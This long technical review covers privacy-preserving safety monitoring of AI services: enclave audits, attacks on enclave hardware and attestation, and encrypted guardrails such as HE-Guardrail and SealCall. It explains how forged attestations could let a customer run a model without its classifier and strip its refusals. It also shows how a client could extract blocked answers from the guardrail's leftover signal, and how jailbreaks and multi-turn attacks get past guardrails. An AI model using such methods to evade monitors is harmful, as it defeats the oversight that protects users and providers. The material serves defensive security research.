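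Enclaves can let auditors test a model without obtaining it. In *Attestable Audits*, the provider and the auditor load the model and the tests into an enclave, which runs the tests and publishes signed results. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written for the enclave company Tinfoil, reports on a more intrusive version that the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran on Tinfoil's enclaves, in which auditors record the model's activations. Confidential mode slowed these audits by about a third on GLM-5.1, a model with some 744 billion parameters, compared with about 7% in ordinary use. Most of the extra delay arose because the recording tool has to switch off the bundling of instructions to the GPU. Even a one-third slowdown would hardly matter for an occasional audit.

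*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) replaces the human auditor with a language model in an enclave, which inspects private data and answers a limited number of yes-or-no questions. A civil liberties group might ask whether any rule in a provider's policy mentions political views. The group would learn very little that could help an abuser and receive a signed record linking the answer to the policy the model examined. But the provider writes the policy and could word it to mislead the model.

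A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Rinberg's post prefers a secret classifier because it is much harder to optimize against. The risk is that its maker could design it to raise false alarms as a signal, reporting fraud when it has actually found something else the maker wants to know about. Limiting verdicts to a few bits doesn't prevent this, because one bit is enough to mark somebody. The commenter suggests combining five classifiers from auditing companies in five countries and releasing a flag only if a majority agrees, so that at least three companies would have to collude. The enclave would have to run five models on every request, and the majority rule would discard correct flags from an honest classifier that was better than the other four at spotting some kind of misuse.

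### Enforcement without surveillance?

All these designs assume that putting a scanner inside a private service is a good idea. Gloria Z, who wrote the MIRI essay as a fellow and notes that it doesn't necessarily reflect the institute's views, argues that it is. Rules on AI could easily lead to mass surveillance, which Gloria Z considers one of the worst ways for AI governance to fail. Enclaves offer an alternative, because an auditor can check that every request passes through the required filters without reading any requests. If a filter flags something, a second private system can decide what to do. Outsiders could also use attestation to verify that a government isn't using AI to spy on people.

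In related arguments on LessWrong, critics don't trust the people who would control such a system. They argue that once every prompt passes through a scanner, anyone who wants to search for something else only has to change the list of what it looks for. They expect governments to demand such changes, citing child protection or public safety. In the debate over *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State*, which concerned data center monitoring, one commenter doubted that a government would choose the privacy-preserving version even if it worked. Apple met similar objections in 2021 when it planned to scan photos on users' phones.

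Whether an attested scanner reduces privacy depends on what it replaces. Most people now use services whose providers can read everything and change their classifiers without telling anyone. A scanner that runs inside an enclave and whose scope is public would be a clear improvement for them. But it would add a means of surveillance to a service like Confer, which cannot read its users' chats. The critics' argument is therefore strongest against a law requiring scanners in every private service.

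### When a government orders the change

Joint signatures and public logs work well against a provider that tries to widen the monitor's scope in secret, but much less well against one that does so openly or is forced to.

| Change | Effect of joint signatures | Effect of a public log |
|---|---|---|
| Provider secretly adds a category | Enclave rejects it | Observers see a new version |
| Provider tells customers to accept a new category or leave | Customers can refuse and lose the service | Everyone can see when it happened |
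| A law openly requires a new category | Customers sign or do without AI | Everyone can see whether the provider complied |
| A secret order targets one customer | Customer would have to sign, and so would find out | Provider must list the special version or have the customer's software reject it |
| A court demands verdicts that the provider already has | None | None |

These measures help most against a secret government order, because the provider can truthfully say that it can't comply without the change becoming visible. A government with enough influence over a chip maker might still obtain forged attestations. More simply, it could order the provider to change the app that checks the signatures and the log on the customer's computer, since that app usually comes from the provider. A large business can avoid this by compiling the app itself from open-source code. Consumers would need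 a public log of app versions and an app store that delivers the same version to everyone.

If a law openly requires the monitor to look for more, these measures can only make the change public. Opponents could then challenge a visible new category called "insulting the president" in court or at an election. A category called "extremism" would be harder to fight, because its name could stay the same in the log for years while the secret policy behind it grew, unless the auditor who approves each new version objected. The auditor has to obey the same government, which is a good reason to have auditors in several countries.

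Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring adds a risk because it keeps encrypted conversations that zero data retention would have deleted. Rinberg ties the private key to the enclave's program, not to a particular plan. If a government forced both the provider and the customer to sign a broader plan, the enclave could apparently apply it to every stored conversation. They could limit the damage by having the enclave create a new key each month and destroy the old one. A new plan would then reach back a few weeks at most, but the provider would also lose its older evidence of misuse.

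## How far can the enclave hardware be trusted?

Joint signatures, public logs and outside audits can be trusted only as far as the chips that sign the attestations. Since the fall of 2025, researchers have repeatedly read the memory of server enclaves or produced false attestations that pass a user's checks. Some of these attacks require a circuit board and a few minutes of physical access to the server, while others require only software.

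### A circuit board in the memory slot

The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to the memory modules, so someone who taps the wires carrying it should be unable to read it. Four attacks get around this protection with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Chips | Cost of parts | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
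| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with older DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD enclave |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 | On TDX, memory contents and forged attestations |

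All four attacks exploit compromises in the way server chips encrypt memory. Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, could protect 512 megabytes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up some of that version's safeguards to cover a terabyte. The newer encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produces the same ciphertext. WireTap and TEE.fail used repeated ciphertexts to work out secret keys. The chips also don't check whether encrypted memory is the latest version, which lets Battering RAM replay old data (The Hacker News, 2025). DDR5 blocks that method, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) shows another way to make the processor read outdated data.

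TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the server's system software, which a cloud operator already has. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail takes three minutes.

The chipmakers don't promise to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats physical attacks of this type as out of scope, as the company did with WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. The same exclusion would presumably cover DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues reported to both companies before publishing it.

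Buyers may not know about the exclusion. RAND's security guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats one company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

### Attacks that need only software

In 2026, researchers also published several attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that don't require physical access to the server. StackWarp, published in January, lets a malicious host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine. Fabricked, published in April, gives the host full access to the protected memory and lets it forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack has a 100% success rate.

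Two more attacks followed in November. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that leaves critical memory protections off even though the chip's start-up checks pass. The host can then read and change the enclave's memory or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* extracts data that a protected machine leaves behind in the processor's cache. Both require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the BIOS, the software that starts the server.

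Chipmakers treat these flaws as their responsibility. AMD's firmware update for Mior and microcode update for Skyfall are both dated August 12, but The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that AMD planned to send server makers some of the remaining updates only in November and December. Intel fixed several serious flaws in TDX's firmware in August (Intel, 2026).

An update protects users only if their software refuses servers that haven't installed it. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* explains that AMD's attestation reports make this possible because the key that signs them depends on the firmware version. The check doesn't help against TEE.fail, because Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date.

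More flaws will probably turn up. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes using Google's Gemini to search the TDX firmware for bugs. The firmware suited a language model because its code has few external dependencies. Attackers can search any published firmware the same way.

### When someone can read the memory

Anyone who can read an enclave's memory can see the data it is processing. For the paralegal's request, that includes the contract, the summary, the classifier's verdict and any log that was supposed to stay inside the enclave.

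De Meulemeester and colleagues switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and then restored the original data. The victim would probably not notice, because the machine kept running and its attestation didn't change. The attack works in TDX's default mode but not in an optional mode with stronger integrity checks.

An attacker who wants to read memory has to tamper with each server separately and sees mostly the data that passes through during the attack. Stolen decryption keys can expose much more. Someone who records encrypted requests to an enclave and later extracts its private key can read all the recorded requests that used that key. Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring is especially vulnerable because one successful attack could decrypt its whole archive of conversations.

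The GPU offers no extra protection here. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that Blackwell GPUs, like the H100, do not encrypt their own memory. Even if they did, an attacker could still read the prompt as it passes through the CPU's enclave.

### When the attestation is false

A forged attestation doesn't reveal any text by itself. It lets someone claim that an approved program is running when it isn't.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the key used to certify an Intel processor's attestations. With it, they could sign a report for any program on any computer, even one without an enclave. They forged an Intel attestation for an AI chat interface built with Phala's software and also presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. The service passed the checks while running unprotected.

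A dishonest provider could use such a key to forge a report with the approved classifier's fingerprint. The paralegal's software would find that fingerprint in the public log and encrypt the contract to a key that the provider holds. The provider could then read the contract, search it for planned mergers or skip the safety check. The log would show nothing unusual, because the forged report lists the same version that everyone else uses. The provider could use one stolen key to forge reports for thousands of ordinary servers, at least until Intel found out and revoked it.

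An attacker can use DDRop to forge attestations without stealing a key. They start a virtual machine containing any program they like and change the record of what it loaded. The hardware then signs the false record. This also works in TDX's stronger mode, but each forged report has to come from a server with an interposer.

A customer can also deceive the provider when the enclave is on the customer's premises. For example, a bank might run a provider's model in its own building, in an enclave that also contains the provider's classifier. The provider relies on attestation to know that the classifier screens every request. A dishonest bank could forge the attestation, run the model without the classifier and send the provider fabricated "harmless" verdicts.

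The provider could lose the model as well. It would normally release the key that decrypts the weights only to an enclave with a valid attestation, so a customer who forged an attestation could get the key. The customer could then retrain the model to remove its refusals. For a model with dangerous capabilities, attestation alone is therefore poor protection against a customer who has unsupervised physical access to the server and as much time as they want.

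Even a genuine attestation can mislead if the user's connection goes to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with ordinary web encryption. His team tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from showing the user a legitimate server's attestation while the user encrypted data to a malicious server. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing, among other systems.

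### What leaks from an intact enclave

An observer can learn a lot about a prompt without breaking any encryption. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the most serious example for AI services. Before a model reads a prompt, a tokenizer looks up the number for each word fragment in a table. The host can't read the enclave's memory, but it can observe which parts of the table the tokenizer uses and reconstruct the text from that.

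Hornetz and colleagues tested the attack on 500 one-sentence questions, each of which the enclave processed only once. They measured how closely the recovered text matched the original, character by character.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Full credit card details recovered from invented profiles | 79.2% | 93.6% |

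The test conditions favored the attacker. Both models had only a billion parameters, and the enclave used a single CPU core and handled one request at a time. A busy commercial service would probably produce noisier measurements. The attack also needed about six hours of preparation, which the attacker would have to repeat whenever the program restarted. But it required no physical access, and running the model on a confidential GPU wouldn't prevent it, because tokenization usually happens on the CPU.

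A safety classifier in the enclave could make this leak worse if it has its own tokenizer, because the host then gets a second chance to observe the same prompt. A pattern matcher that looks up phrases in a table could leak in a similar way. A probe avoids the problem because it needs no tokenizer of its own.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) leaves the fix to the software inside the enclave. Hornetz and colleagues replaced the tokenizer's table with one whose access pattern looks the same for every word. This made lookups 52 to 369 times slower, but they still took microseconds per token, so a 1,000-token prompt would take milliseconds longer. *OTRO* (2026) takes the same approach. In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues warned Intel and six companies with an interest in private AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple.

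Other users can sometimes learn about a prompt too. Many services save computation by reusing the key-value cache when two prompts begin the same way, which makes the second answer start sooner. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) shows that an attacker can use these timing differences to reconstruct another user's prompt piece by piece. An enclave that shares its cache among customers would have the same weakness. Separate caches for each customer would prevent this but require more computation.

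Someone who can only watch the network may still be able to tell what a conversation is about. Chatbots usually stream their answers a few tokens at a time, and TLS hides the words but not the size and timing of each packet. CyberInsider reports that Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft tested an attack called Whisper Leak on 28 models, with over 21,000 queries per model. In a simulation with 10,000 other conversations for every one about a sensitive topic such as money laundering, they found that for many of the models they could identify 5–20% of the sensitive conversations with no false alarms.

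OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random text of varying length to the stream, which hides the true size of each piece. Providers can also send tokens in larger batches. A service that already holds back text until a classifier has checked it could release that text in batches and get some of this protection with no added drawback. Neither measure hides the pattern completely.

### Who could mount these attacks

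De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways to get an interposer into a server: an insider with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, and a government that compels access. More people could carry out the other attacks.

| Attacker | What they could obtain | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Data center insider or owner | Prompts and forged attestations | Physical security, which doesn't stop an owner |
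| Government with access to the server | The same | Servers in several countries |
| Criminal who has taken over the host's system software | Prompts, through software flaws or the tokenizer | Updates and a tokenizer that hides its lookups |
| Customer who keeps the enclave | False verdicts and the model's weights | Keeping dangerous models in the provider's cloud |
| Another user of the service | Parts of prompts | Separate caches |
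| Someone watching the network | Topics of conversations | Padding and batching |

Enclaves still offer considerable protection against ordinary hacking, because a remote criminal can't install a circuit board. They are weakest against whoever owns the data center. A provider that rents servers from a separate cloud company would need that company's help to mount a physical attack on its own users, but a provider that runs its models in its own data centers would not.

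The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that users have to judge an enclave's location separately from its attestation. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now try to prove that their servers are in a secure data center, or accept only particular processors known to be in one. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a system for this. Such checks could stop a customer from passing off a server in its basement as one in a cloud data center, but they don't protect users from the data center's operator.

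Random assignment of requests makes it harder to target one person. If an attacker has tampered with one server in 1,000, a single prompt has a 0.1% chance of reaching it. But for a law firm that sends 1,000 requests, the chance that at least one reaches it is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

The attacker therefore can't choose whose prompts to read but will see some prompts from most heavy users. This protection works only if the attacker can't steer requests, and relays like Apple's help prevent that by hiding the sender. It doesn't help against a provider with a stolen attestation key, because every server could then be a fake enclave.

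Better memory encryption would remove the underlying weakness, but only in new processors. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in its current chips with an update, and Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory connection to remain possible for the foreseeable future. AMD's newest chips hide an enclave's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but TEE.fail reads it from the memory connection.

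## Can prompts be screened while they stay encrypted?

With homomorphic encryption (HE), the paralegal's firm would not have to trust chips, memory modules or data center staff. Her software keeps the only decryption key, and the provider's machines compute only on ciphertext. A safety classifier is also a computation, so it can run on ciphertext too. In September 2026, South Korean researchers presented a guardrail that works this way. It can replace a harmful answer with a refusal, but nobody at the provider can tell that it has done so.

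### Arithmetic on hidden numbers

Encrypted language models mostly use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext, each in its own slot. The server can add or multiply ciphertexts slot by slot, and rotate the numbers from one slot to another. Suppose two slots hold 3 and 5, taken from the encoded prompt, and the model's weights for them are 2 and 4. The server multiplies the slots by the weights, which aren't encrypted, and gets 6 and 20 in encrypted form. It then rotates a copy to get 20 and 6 and adds the two ciphertexts. Both slots now hold 26, which is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4, but the server can't read the 3, the 5 or the 26. A language model consists largely of such weighted sums.

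Each multiplication uses up one of the ciphertext's "levels". When none are left, the server has to refresh the ciphertext, an operation called bootstrapping, before it can multiply again. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system that can use 13 levels between refreshes. A refresh takes 368 milliseconds on an H100, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication, and the system needs 1,072 of them to produce one token with GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents much faster software, which takes 19 milliseconds per refresh on the same type of GPU, though with different settings.

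Language models also need functions such as *e*^*x* and 1/*x*, which the server can't compute exactly by adding and multiplying. It instead uses a polynomial that stays close to the function over a limited range. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* that a wider range requires a polynomial with more terms. A few unusually large numbers inside the model widen the range and slow the whole computation, so the researchers adjust the model beforehand to spread those numbers out.

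These stand-ins take up much of the time. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that nonlinear steps accounted for more than 70% of the time an earlier system spent generating text. They moved some of these steps to a second encryption scheme, which looks up results in encrypted tables. In one example, this cut the time for a softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, from 44 seconds to 22.

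The server also can't determine whether a condition on encrypted data holds, so it can't follow an if-then rule directly. It has to compute both outcomes and combine them arithmetically. A guardrail on encrypted text has to work the same way, because "block the answer if it is harmful" is an if-then rule.

### Minutes for every token

A model reads a whole prompt in one pass but writes its answer one token at a time, so the two stages require very different amounts of computation.

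| Measured by | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B writes one token | One A100 | 5.2–6.8 minutes |
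| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small reads the prompt | One H100 | 77 minutes |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small writes one token | One H100 | 9 minutes |

A 200-token summary of the paralegal's contract would take about 17 hours at the rate Yu and colleagues estimate from timings of the separate steps.

In most of these systems, the user's computer also has to stay online, because it decrypts the model's scores after each step, picks the next token and sends it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat's server picks the token under encryption, so the user can disconnect until the answer is ready. Their system is slow, but picking the tokens takes only about 2% of the server's time.

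Classifying a short text takes much less computation. You et al. ran BERT-base, a small model often used for classification, on encrypted text in 15 seconds on one H100 GPU and 5 seconds on eight. A safety classifier of that size could therefore screen a prompt in a small fraction of the time the main model needs. But a provider gains little from screening encrypted prompts if its main model still needs them decrypted, so whether anyone uses the method depends on how fast the main model can run on encrypted text.

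### Several servers, many messages

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) avoids most of this heavy arithmetic by splitting the prompt among parties that exchange messages while they compute. A matrix multiplication needs only one round of messages, but a step like softmax needs several, and each round takes at least as long as a message takes to cross the network. With HE, by contrast, the user can send one ciphertext and receive one back.

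*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems of both kinds. Only one of the 1,891 possible pairs had been tested under similar enough conditions to compare directly, so the figures below show orders of magnitude, not a ranking. The right-hand column is the paper's projection.

| Method | Time per token, 7–13 billion parameters | Data sent per token | Time per token, 70 billion parameters |
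|---|---|---|---|
| MPC, two parties plus a dealer who prepares keys | 23–38 seconds | 12–19 GB | About 2 minutes |
| MPC, three servers | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB | About 27 minutes |
| HE and MPC combined, two parties | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB | About 2.3 hours |
| HE alone, 32 requests at once | 52 seconds | Not given | About 8 minutes |
| HE alone, one request | About 28 minutes | Not given | About 4 hours |

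The fastest method requires the dealer to supply 255–419 GB of single-use keys before each query, and the times in the table don't include the time this takes. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the keys would grow to about 1.4 terabytes.

Researchers keep reducing these overheads. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran GPT-2 on 128 tokens in 1.07 seconds between two servers, with 0.78 GB of traffic and 11.9 GB of keys. For BERT-base, its estimated delay grows from about 3 seconds on a fast local network to 10 seconds over a slower, more distant connection. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines HE with MPC and cuts the total delay by a factor of 1.3 to 9.8 compared with earlier combinations.

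However, the models run under full cryptographic protection are still small. By Das and colleagues' count, the largest has 13 billion parameters, a record that has stood since 2024, while commercial models have passed a trillion. They estimate that such protection slows a 70-billion-parameter model by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Models this small and slow are not much use to criminals either, so providers have some time to work out how to screen encrypted prompts.

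### A guardrail that works on ciphertext

Research on encrypted inference usually treats the server as the threat. In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) add a malicious client, who follows the encryption protocol but asks for something harmful, perhaps with a jailbreak. The server in their threat model also follows the protocol, but would read the prompt if it could.

A request goes through these steps:

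1. The client encrypts the prompt and sends it. Only the client has the decryption key.
2. The server runs Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the ciphertext. At each step the model selects a token, which the server holds as an encrypted list *Y* with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The chosen token's entry is 1 and the others are 0.
3. The server runs a guardrail, which produces an encrypted safety score *p*. A score above the threshold δ means that the prompt is harmless.
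4. The server turns the score into an encrypted gate,

*g* = (1 + sgn(*p* − δ)) / 2,

where sgn is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The gate is therefore 1 for a harmless prompt and 0 for a harmful one.

5. The server combines the model's token *Y* with the matching token *R* of a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request", and returns

*Z* = *gY* + (1 − *g*)*R* + noise.

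The client receives the model's answer if *g* is 1 and the refusal if *g* is 0. The server does the same arithmetic in both cases and can't tell which one the client receives.

The client must not be able to send the guardrail one prompt and the model another. Min and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the client follows the protocol. A provider that didn't want to rely on this assumption could send the same ciphertext to both.

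### Why a blocked answer can leak

The server can't compute sgn exactly, so it uses three polynomials, one after another. The resulting gate may be slightly off, for example 0.01 instead of 0. Min and colleagues show the consequence with a vocabulary of only four tokens. Suppose the model has selected the first token and the refusal calls for the fourth:

*Y* = (1, 0, 0, 0) and *R* = (0, 0, 0, 1).

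Without noise, the client would receive

0.01 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 0.99 × (0, 0, 0, 1) = (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99).

Ordinary software would pick the largest entry, the fourth, and display the refusal. But a malicious client could look at the second-largest entry, the first, and learn which token the guardrail suppressed. By doing this at every position, the client could read the whole blocked answer.

The noise hides the leftover. The server draws a fresh random list ξ for each output and multiplies it by 1 − *g*, so the noise is strong when the guardrail blocks an answer and disappears when it lets one through. With ξ = (0.12, −0.08, 0.15, −0.05), the client receives approximately

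(0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94).

The fourth entry is still the largest, but the second-largest is now the third, which has nothing to do with the blocked answer.

This protects a single response, but a client might get around it by sending the same prompt many times. The model always picks its highest-scoring token, so *Y* stays the same while the noise changes. If the noise averages zero and has a typical size of 0.1, averaging over 10,000 repeats reduces it to about 0.001, and the leftover 0.01 becomes easy to see. Each repeat currently takes hours, so the attack is impractical. The server could also shrink the leftover by replacing *g* with 3*g*² − 2*g*³, which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but turns 0.01 into about 0.0003. The client would then need about 11 million repeats to get an equally clear result.

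If a prompt scores almost exactly at the threshold, its gate may come out near 0.5, so the model's token and the refusal's token both stand out above the noise. In effect, the guardrail lets slightly more through than a strict cutoff at the threshold would.

### How much it catches

Min and colleagues tested three existing guardrails in encrypted form. Llama Guard 3 is a separate 8-billion-parameter model that reads the prompt. JBShield checks the main model's activations for signs of both harmful content and a jailbreak. GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant reply, computes how training on that pair would change the model, and compares the changes with those that known harmful prompts produce.

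JBShield and GradSafe need access to the main model's internals, which a provider has even when the user's data is encrypted. None of the three reads the model's answer, because checking the finished answer would add to an already long wait. The system therefore shares the weakness that Cunningham and colleagues found in classifiers that don't see the prompt and the answer together.

The tests used 2,215 attacks from six families and 1,805 harmless prompts.

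| | No guardrail | Llama Guard | JBShield | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that got a harmful answer | 11.0% | 7.1% | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| Attacks the guardrail let through | 100% | 38.7% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 0 | 33 (1.83%) | 1 (0.06%) | 3 (0.17%) |
| Extra GPU memory | None | About 140 GiB | About 5 GiB | About 110 GiB |
| Extra delay | None | None | None | None |

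(The attack figures are averages over the six families, which differ in size.)

The encrypted guardrails made the same decision as their unencrypted versions in 99.7% of cases, so any weakness comes from the guardrails rather than the encryption. JBShield blocked 23% of the attacks on average but didn't reduce the success rate, so it stopped only attacks that would have failed anyway. Llama Guard blocked 61% but prevented only about a third of the harmful answers. It did much better against GCG, which adds computer-generated strings of text to a prompt, and cut that attack's success rate from 13% to 2%.

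ActorAttack spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. All three guardrails let through at least 98.5% of these sessions, and the attack's success rate stayed at about 16%.

Screening added no delay because the guardrail ran on a second H200 GPU and finished while the first was still generating the 200-token answer. The provider would therefore need more hardware. It can avoid Llama Guard's extra memory by packing both models' data into the same ciphertexts, using an extension of the method in *MOAI* (2026), but a set of ciphertexts then holds eight screened requests instead of sixteen unscreened ones.

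### Withheld without a record

The server never learns *g*. It can withhold a harmful answer but, as Min and colleagues built it, can't warn the user's employer, count the attempts or suspend the account. Its records show who sent a request and when, but a blocked request for a nerve agent looks the same as the paralegal's contract. Min and colleagues point out that HE also prevents operators from reading a conversation when automated checks fail, as they can on ordinary services.

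An attacker can therefore keep trying, as with an enclave that blocks silently. At the 7.1% success rate measured with Llama Guard, and if attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.929^10 ≈ 52%.

For now, the main obstacle is the waiting time. At 17 hours per answer, 300 attempts would occupy one GPU for about seven months. The wait will shorten as encrypted inference gets faster, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient private inference may make abuse harder to monitor. They suggest access controls, request limits, and checks on outputs wherever someone is authorized to see them. A business customer could run those checks if its own server holds the key and decrypts answers for its staff. A lone abuser would hold the key, so the provider would have only access controls and request limits.

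Keeping the verdict from the provider also has advantages. The user doesn't have to worry much that the classifier secretly searches prompts for planned mergers, because the provider couldn't read the result. At worst, a secret classifier could censor or alter answers. The provider can also keep its classifier secret and update it at any time, whereas an attested enclave would require it to publish a new fingerprint with each update.

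### Letting the verdict out

A provider that wants to suspend abusers needs to recover some information from the encrypted data. It can't decrypt *g*, because the client holds the key. It could ask the client to decrypt the verdict and send it back, but an abuser would always report "harmless".

The server could make it difficult for the client to lie by picking two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, for each request and returning an encrypted *ga* + (1 − *g*)*b* along with the answer. The client would decrypt this number and send it back before making another request. An abuser whose prompt set off the guardrail would receive roughly *b* and would have no way to guess *a*, the number that stands for "harmless". A client that refused to reply would lose access.

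However, sending decrypted numbers back to the server is risky. Decrypted CKKS results contain tiny errors, and researchers have shown that a server can work out the secret key if it sees enough of these results. Kanpak and Unat's system avoids this attack because its client never returns anything it has decrypted. A client that did report verdicts would need to round them or add noise first.

Even if the key stays safe, HE doesn't prove to the client which computation produced the returned number. The server could replace *g* with the answer to "Does this contract mention a merger?" and learn one bit about each request. An enclave's verdict can carry more information, but attestation at least identifies the code that produced it. To offer the same assurance, an HE provider would have to prove that it ran the agreed guardrail, which would add to a computation that is already very slow.

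Revealing only whether an account has reached a threshold would tell the provider much less. After each request, the server would add 1 − *g* to an encrypted running total, and once a week the client would decrypt only whether the total had reached ten. The provider could then suspend the account without learning which prompts were responsible. A dishonest provider would get one bit a week instead of one per request.

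The gate has to be very accurate for such a count to work. If harmless prompts produce a gate of 0.99 instead of 1, each adds 0.01 to the total, and 1,000 of them look like ten violations. The formula that shrinks the leftover in a blocked answer also turns 0.99 into 0.9997, so 1,000 harmless prompts would add only 0.3. The provider would still have to tie each account to one encryption key, or an abuser could reset the count by generating a new key.

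The server could use the count without revealing it. Once the encrypted total reached ten, the same kind of arithmetic could set the gate to 0 for every later request, and the account would receive only refusals. This would suspend an abuser without anyone at the provider knowing, but it would also lock out innocent people. Llama Guard blocked 1.37% of the ordinary harmless prompts in Min and colleagues' tests, and at that rate an honest user would reach ten flags after about 730 requests. The total would therefore have to reset to zero every week or so, and users would need a way to complain.

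MPC offers another way to release a verdict, without the user's help. After two servers run the guardrail together, each holds one share of the result, and they can reveal it by exchanging shares. If an independent organization ran the second server, it could agree to reveal only verdicts. A provider that wanted to search for mergers would then need that organization's cooperation. But if the two operators colluded, they could also combine their shares of the prompt and read all of it.

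| Design | Who learns of a flagged prompt | What the provider can do | What it could learn by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted guardrail as published | User | Withhold that answer | Nothing |
| Encrypted count that locks the account | User | Withhold later answers too | Nothing |
| User returns each verdict | User and provider | Count flags and suspend | 1 bit per request |
| User returns a weekly threshold result | User; provider learns only that the account passed ten | Suspend | 1 bit per week |
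| Two servers reveal each verdict | User and provider | Count flags and suspend | Everything, if both servers collude |

Neither of the two designs that hide the verdict completely helps the provider link an abuser's accounts, report a crime or improve its classifier.

### An encrypted check that works for the user

Encrypted screening is much faster if the user is honest. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes SealCall, which lets the operator of an AI agent hire an outside company to check the agent's actions without showing that company any private data.

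They give the example of an office agent that is allowed to read internal prices but may send a customer only the public version of a quotation. A malicious instruction hidden in a document might trick the agent into sending the internal prices. To recognize the mistake, the checking company would normally need to see the user's instructions, the message and its source.

SealCall avoids this by placing a trusted program, the controller, on the user's side:

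1. Before the agent uses a tool, such as an email program, the controller collects the user's task, the proposed action and the relevant history.
2. It turns them into a list of numbers, encrypts the list and sends it to the checking company.
3. The company's server measures how similar the list is to encrypted examples of unsafe actions, and returns the encrypted results.
4. The controller decrypts the results. If the highest similarity reaches a threshold, it blocks the action. Otherwise it lets the agent proceed, but only with exactly the action that was checked.

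Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 proposed tool calls from public data sets, of which 535 were unsafe. It achieved a mean F1 of 0.840, on a scale from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. At that setting it blocked 11% of the safe calls, which would probably annoy people who use agents all day. They also tested it on 80 constructed situations, each with four versions that differed only in what the user had authorized, such as who could receive a message. SealCall did not classify all four versions correctly in any of these situations, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to detect when an agent exceeds its authority.

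Encrypted scoring took 0.176 seconds per call on a single processor thread. The decision matched the unencrypted one in all 760 measurements, which covered SealCall and three alternatives. SealCall is fast because its server only compares short lists of numbers. A typical configuration compares 256 numbers with each of 16 examples, and needs no polynomial stand-ins or refreshing. The language model that turns the text into numbers runs unencrypted on the user's side.

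It is less clear that the encryption is worth the trouble. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.913 on the same data and took 0.043 seconds under encryption in a representative test. Once the controller has prepared the numbers, it could do SealCall's comparison itself without encryption in about 19 microseconds, roughly 9,000 times faster than with encryption. Even if the checking company keeps its examples on its own server, a controller that sends suitable queries can reconstruct them from the similarities it gets back. The main benefit is that a specialist company can maintain the examples for its customers.

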